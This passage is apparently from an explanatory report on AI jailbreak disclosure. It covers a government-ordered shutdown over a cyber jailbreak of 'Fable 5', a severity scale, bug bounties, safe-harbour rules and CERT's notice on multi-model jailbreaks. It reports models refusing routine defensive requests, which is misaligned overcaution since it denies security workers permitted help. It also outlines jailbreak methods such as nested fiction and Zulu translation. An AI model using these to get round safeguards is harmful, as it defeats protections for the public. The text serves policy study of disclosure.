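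Moussouris agreed that the capability was ordinary. She argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that a model that can't help with this is worse at defence. Her opinion carries weight because she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped negotiate export-control exemptions for defensive security work. CyberScoop reported that dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. By Moussouris's account, the colleagues who joined her hadn't read the paper, so their signatures are weaker evidence about the jailbreak than about how much defenders valued the model.

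David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the government. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that the jailbreak bypassed the barrier between a consumer product and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He added that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a way around that barrier unimportant.

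Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, while Sacks judged it by what it might get Fable 5 to do. Amazon's experiment gives little evidence about the latter, because the researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted. Finding those doesn't show that the jailbreak would get Fable 5 to find flaws no other model can. Anthropic's comparison doesn't rule that out either, since it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report and not harder code. Testing the jailbreak on code whose flaws only Mythos can find might have settled the matter.

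The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Sacks says the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to repair the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he declined. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company, according to Politico's reporting as summarised in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government hadn't mentioned a national security threat before it set the 90-minute deadline, and an Anthropic source told Axios that the company received no further details of the threat on the call. Anthropic kept the model running until the directive arrived, and Amodei argued on the calls that the jailbreak was narrow. A repair within 90 minutes was hardly possible, since by the company's own account a new classifier can take days to deploy.

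Other grievances had made officials quicker to act. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations that would get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to *Washington Post* reporting that Herrera and Nolan describe. The National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a further suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says the White House never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Sacks denied any link with that dispute, while Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was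 the real motive.

The jailbreak triggered the shutdown but does not fully explain it. A similar finding about another company's model would probably have led to a private report and a patch. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same threat, because none matched Mythos's abilities.

### The safety margin

Amazon's finding mattered partly because it involved a request that Anthropic had chosen to block without thinking it very dangerous. Repairing a program and breaking into it both start with finding its flaws, and a classifier that sees only the request can't tell who is asking. In a post published after the model's return, Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four groups:

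| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share |
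| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks anyway. As an invented example, suppose a classifier estimates the chance that each request is harmful. A company that blocked only requests rated above 50% would let through a harmful one rated 30%. Blocking everything above 5% would catch that request, but it would also block every harmless one rated between 5% and 50%. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

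A wide margin also changes what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets an answer to a request inside the margin. The more serious kinds, narrow and universal, unlock behaviour that is actually dangerous. Anthropic classes every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, as minor.

That fits the finding of known flaws, which belongs to the low-risk group. It fits the exploit code less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic generation of exploits. The code was a crude demonstration, and a small, older model can also write it, so it isn't much of a weapon. But by the company's categories, it is closer to what the classifiers are meant to stop than the word "minor" suggests.

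The classifiers' safety margin means that some legitimate requests are blocked. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions is an average over all customers and counts correct blocks as well as mistakes, so it is a poor guide to what a security professional will experience. One practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US found that routine terms in defensive work often set off the classifiers. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable 5 rejected even a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. These complaints date from before Anthropic tightened the safeguards.

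### Did the new classifier repair the weakness?

During the shutdown, Anthropic worked with the government and trained an improved classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

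The change does more than block the reported example, because Anthropic describes a classifier that recognises a kind of behaviour rather than a particular wording. But the 99% figure covers only the specific technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how far they departed from the originals. Under the four-step retest described earlier, Anthropic has reported a good result on the published attack and perhaps on its variants. Its announcement includes no test by someone who knew how the new classifier worked and tried to get around it. Even at a 1% failure rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance of getting at least one reply.

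The fix does worst on the harmless requests in that retest. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags benign requests more often in routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say by how much. Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour without weakening the model for defence. She was right about that drawback, though a fix was possible if Anthropic's figure is correct. In July she was still criticising "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while adversaries carry on.

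Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. A user who repeats Amazon's experiment may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8. This is consistent with Anthropic's aim of keeping the public away from abilities that only a Mythos-class model has, but it means the new classifier does little about the output that alarmed the government.

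Anthropic says it built the classifier to block the behaviour that Amazon's researchers reported, and few other cases since 2023 connect a finding to a fix so directly. But the finding alone might not have led to the fix. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and even after training the classifier it described the behaviour as routine defensive work. The government's order made the fix a condition of selling the model.

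Independent evidence on Fable 5 since its return is encouraging but indirect. In July it withstood FAR AI's tests, which used combinations of simple, public techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them too, but by early August someone had found a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Withstanding one test of public methods is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do against a new method.

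### A scale for the next jailbreak

During the June dispute nobody had an agreed way to decide whether a jailbreak was serious. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things:

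- Capability gain (*G*) is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- Breadth (*B*) is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation (*W*) is how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability (*D*) is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets full marks.

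The provisional level *L* is then

$$L=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } G=0\\ \text{band}(G+B+W+D) & \text{if } G>0\end{cases}$$

where "band" converts the total into a level from 0 to 4. Assessors may raise the final level above *L*, for instance if no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. Capability gain has a special role, because a zero there ends the scoring whatever the other three would have been.

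Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken an AI model into finding it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. A technique that found only that flaw would have scored nothing for breadth, but assessors could still have raised its severity level, because Anthropic lists a novel critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to do so. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak today would provide no capability gain and be rated CJS-0.

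Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would probably also score CJS-0, because weaker models produced the same results. If both sides had accepted the scale in June, they would have had to argue only about whether that comparison was complete. Sacks's worry about what else the technique might unlock would still count, but someone would have had to show that it unlocked something more.

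Because the baseline rises as companies release more capable models, a given jailbreak's severity rating falls over time, even though attackers as a group can do more. If the baseline includes models that anyone can easily jailbreak, one company's weak safeguards also lower the ratings of jailbreaks of other companies' models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. That system's base score describes the flaw itself and doesn't fall when other tools improve.

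CNAS had proposed a different test four days before Anthropic announced its own. The two overlap on three questions:

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what it unlocks, compared with what is already available? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests or tasks does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
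| How much work turns it into an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | Not a separate question |
| Does it work in one reply, a conversation or a long task by an agent? | Not a separate question | Depth |

The larger difference is who scores the jailbreaks. CNAS wants the government's AI testing body and the National Security Agency to receive each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, and test the attack on models from across the industry. That would have produced the comparison that was missing on 12 June. Anthropic's draft lets developers score jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to companies grading their own jailbreaks, because admitting to a serious one damages their reputation. The rule against lowering a score doesn't stop a company from assigning a low one at the start.

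Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how it responds to jailbreaks, and will begin mitigations immediately for the worst class. It has also opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Wider adoption of the scale was still at an early stage in August, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave called on other developers to join and to extend the work to other catastrophic risks. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. The government did not promise to consult the scale before it acts. The official who spoke to Axios in June said only that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration before release.

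## Where can an outsider report a jailbreak, and what happens next?

Amazon's researchers reported their jailbreak of Fable 5 directly to Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive could raise it with the Treasury Secretary. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such contacts. OpenAI never acknowledged a report from Shen, Chen and colleagues on the shared prompts they had collected. Schoene and Canca reported chatbots that gave self-harm advice and got only automated replies. Many outsiders have also broken a company's terms of service just by running the test.

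### The risks of testing without permission

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) described these problems in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Their coauthors included Yong, who had led the Zulu study, and Zeng, who had led the persuasion study. They found that the terms of service at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies prohibited jailbreaking. Under such terms, a company can close a researcher's account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal, and can also sue. Losing an account may also stop the researcher's other work, which often depends on the same access.

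The group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They describe one case, in which an artist showed that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. The suspensions came without refunds and soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

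By the group's own account, OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and the many published jailbreaks of its models suggest that the rules didn't stop most determined researchers. The rules may have a larger effect on what people study and how they report it. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers may study milder attacks instead of the most important ones, or share results only with close contacts because nobody has told them what they may publish. This evidence comes from informal discussions among Longpre's group and their colleagues, who had all decided to do such research, so it leaves out anyone the rules deterred completely.

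How two US laws apply to jailbreaks is also unsettled. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue over unauthorised access to its computers, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its models amounted to hacking.

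Many companies promise not to sue people who look for ordinary software flaws, and the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. AI safety research has no comparable protection, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

### Two kinds of safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue anyone who tested its systems in good faith and followed its disclosure rules, which usually require testers to report a problem promptly and keep it confidential for about 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also try not to suspend these people's accounts, and would reinstate anyone it had penalised by mistake. Both promises would cover testing for jailbreaks and everything else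 the usage policy forbids. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, announced the group's open letter making the same request, which more than 350 researchers and advocates signed.

A safe harbour might also protect people who only pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, not who they were, so someone who misused the answers would have no defence in court. This reply works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a court can examine a person's conduct a year later, while a company that suspects a user of seeking help with a weapon has to decide at once whether to cut off their access.

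For accounts, the group suggested that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan already had a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data.

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" before publication. Longpre and colleagues state that OpenAI did this in response to their draft, which is firmer evidence of the paper's influence than timing alone. They thought the scope of the safe harbour was still ambiguous.

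Anthropic's wording has changed less. The 2024 paper criticised Anthropic and Meta for reserving "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, because a company could then withdraw the protection whenever it liked. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026 contains the same phrase, though the company also says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its guidelines.

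In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Nearly a year later, few had kept the promise, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. Some testers get technical protection. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, used accounts that were exempt from bans when it attacked the companies' classifiers. But the institute is a government body, and a graduate student can't easily make the same arrangement.

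### One weakness in eight chatbots

Safe harbour protects people who report jailbreaks, but it doesn't determine which companies they should tell. Many jailbreaks work on several competing products. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI* that in 2025 the security firm HiddenLayer found a single prompt that jailbroke almost all leading models, including Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A company that receives such a report has little reason to warn its rivals.

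Outsiders can report software flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, an independent coordinator that is part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It informs the affected suppliers and publishes a notice. In 2025 it handled two jailbreaks this way, one reported by David Kuzsmar and one by Jacob Liddle. Its notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), outlines both methods without printing the prompts.

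Kuzsmar's method, which he named Inception, put one fictional scenario inside another. According to the notice, it worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. Liddle's method, which began by asking the chatbot how it should not reply to a request, worked on all of these except Meta AI. Almost identical wording worked on every service, which suggests an industry-wide weakness. CERT rated each jailbreak as low in severity, but thought their reach made an attack more likely.

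The notice came out on 25 April 2025. It records when each company heard and what it replied:

| Company | Told by CERT | Days before publication | Reply in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Statement dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | | |

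DeepSeek replied that nothing had leaked, because the model had made up the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the reported example. It called the attack a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protections. The notice marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, even though it also lists DeepSeek among the affected services. DeepSeek seems to have meant that a jailbreak isn't the kind of flaw these notices are meant to cover.

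It is even harder to establish what changed. According to the notice, "various affected vendors" had sent statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the notice includes only DeepSeek's statement, which mentions no specific change, and doesn't identify any service that changed. Some companies may have told CERT privately what they did. Without a published retest, outsiders can't tell whether those companies blocked only two sets of prompts or made broader changes.

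CERT made sure that seven companies heard about the same attacks, five of them seven weeks before the public did, but it had no way to make them answer. A more recent complaint suggests that this is still a problem. *Anthropic* (2026), from the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, describes how a researcher working with people from CERT explained several ways past Claude's protections in July. On 5 December the site reported the researcher's claim that Anthropic doesn't answer emails about its mistakes and that a jailbreak still works. The allegation comes from one side and doesn't establish what Anthropic did with the reports.

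### What the bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. When OpenAI opened one in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. People could report jailbreaks through a separate form but were not paid for them. OpenAI paid up to $20,000 for software flaws, and its rules forbade researchers to publish what they had submitted.

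Google (2023) decided which reports to accept according to who could be harmed. It excluded jailbreaks in a person's own session, but accepted hidden instructions that change another user's account and attacks that extract sensitive, non-public training data. It also excluded harmful uses that other tools already allow, such as finding a flaw in open-source software. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably have earned nothing under those rules, because weaker models could also find the flaws it found.

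Google kept the exclusion when it set up a separate AI programme in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the top reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data in a major product. Bonuses can raise it to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google wants people to report jailbreaks through each product's feedback function, which it also offers for complaints about false answers.

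OpenAI (2026) also kept its exclusion of jailbreaks when it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. The bounty covers abuse that doesn't count as a software flaw, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's agent. OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, but only if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", much the same test it applied in 2023.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for universal jailbreaks on the most dangerous subjects, through programmes with selected participants. Anthropic described its first two in Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* and Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). OpenAI set out its own terms in OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) made the GPT-5.5 programme permanent and doubled the reward.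 The table also includes the programme that Anthropic opened after Fable 5 returned:

| Programme | What an attacker has to break | Top reward | Access and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Unreleased safeguards, on weapons and cybersecurity | $15,000 | Invitation only |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on weapons | $25,000 | Invitation only |
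| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, on ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 | By application or invitation, with a nondisclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5, on five biology questions, without setting off moderation | $25,000 | By application or invitation, with a nondisclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | $50,000 | By application, with a nondisclosure agreement |
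| Anthropic, 2026 | Fable 5, on cybersecurity | None announced | Security researchers, through HackerOne |

These programmes focus on universal jailbreaks, so they leave out most of what outsiders have found since 2023. Yong's Zulu translations and the self-harm scripts that Schoene and Canca wrote would have earned nothing. Under its ordinary bounty policy, Anthropic asks people to report such findings by email, with enough detail to reproduce the problem. It promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but the policy doesn't make clear whether that covers an emailed jailbreak.

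### Why a software bug is easier to fix

Researchers at the company Parameter found a serious but ordinary security flaw in October 2026. Goyal (2026) explains in *Do the Math* that an attacker could take over someone's ChatGPT account by getting them to open a link to a shared conversation, and could then read their private chats. OpenAI rated the flaw P1, normally reserved for the most urgent problems, and fixed it on 26 October. Parameter published a detailed account two days later. OpenAI paid $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, called "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw.

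OpenAI raised its rewards for software flaws within days. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. The company promised to pay the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days, so Parameter may eventually have received more than $5,000.

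The flaw had a clean fix because it broke a definite rule that code from a stranger's shared conversation should never be able to act as the person who opens it. One component accepted instructions without checking where they came from. Engineers can find such a component, fix it, and rerun the researchers' demonstration to confirm that it fails. Everyone who opens ChatGPT then gets the repaired version, so Parameter's account was of little use to attackers by the time it was published.

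Engineers have no such component to repair when they fix a jailbreak. A model uses the same knowledge to answer a pharmacist's question about a dangerous dose as it does to answer a poisoner's. Training it to refuse the poisoner can also make it refuse harmless requests, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion found when they fixed GPT-3.5's past-tense weakness. OpenAI's engineers didn't face that tradeoff when they closed Parameter's route into people's accounts.

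Confirming a jailbreak is harder too. For attacks that hijack a user's agent, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires success at least 50% of the time. The randomly altered prompts that Hughes and colleagues found worked again only about 20% of the time, so they would fail such a test. They would still be useful to an attacker, who could send one ten times and succeed at least once with a probability of

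$$1-(1-0.2)^{10}\approx 0.89$$

if each attempt were independent.

Some attacks on AI models have clean fixes because they rely on information leaked by the service around the model, as with the API options that Carlini and colleagues exploited. Google's 2023 rules treat the theft of a confidential model's exact weights as an ordinary security flaw and offer a reward for reporting it.

### Should researchers publish a jailbreak?

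Software researchers commonly report a flaw in private, wait for an agreed period, often 90 days, and then publish. This works well if the company fixes the flaw in that time. But a company may need much longer to make a model resist a whole jailbreak technique, and may never manage it, so publishing can give more people a jailbreak that still works.

A jailbreak is most dangerous when attackers who couldn't have invented it can copy it. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this by giving a jailbreak zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That is a sensible way to measure the immediate danger, but it also lets a company lower a jailbreak's severity rating by keeping it secret, without fixing anything.

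Secrecy also leaves outsiders with only the company's word that a fix works. Egler and colleagues could retest old fine-tuning attacks on OpenAI's service because other researchers had published the methods. OpenAI's biology bounties prevent such tests. The nondisclosure agreements for the 2025 and GPT-5.5 programmes cover every prompt, answer and finding, so a participant who broke the model couldn't say so or later report that the attack still worked. Moussouris made a similar objection to OpenAI's original bounty in 2023, telling TechTarget that flaws the company chose not to fix could still pose a significant risk and that the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements for pay that isn't guaranteed.

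A strict agreement can also stop researchers from warning other companies. If a prompt from OpenAI's bounty also worked on Gemini, terms covering all prompts and findings would seem to forbid telling Google. Anthropic's policy on software flaws is more open and lets researchers report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. But Anthropic also asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing, and it sets no deadline for doing so.

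Many researchers, among them Zeng's and Li's teams, publish the method and hold back the working material. How much this protects anyone depends on the attack. A reader told in one sentence that GPT-4 answered harmful requests in Zulu can try the attack with a free translation service. By contrast, the UK institute's automated attack on classifiers is slow to reproduce even with expert help, so an outline gives a novice very little.

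A coordinator such as CERT could retest jailbreaks for outsiders. It would keep the working prompts private, run them on each company's current chatbot before and after a fix, and publish only the success rates. In the 2025 case, readers could have seen from those rates which of the eight services had changed. CERT would need accounts that the companies agreed not to suspend, the protection that Longpre and colleagues requested for researchers in 2024.
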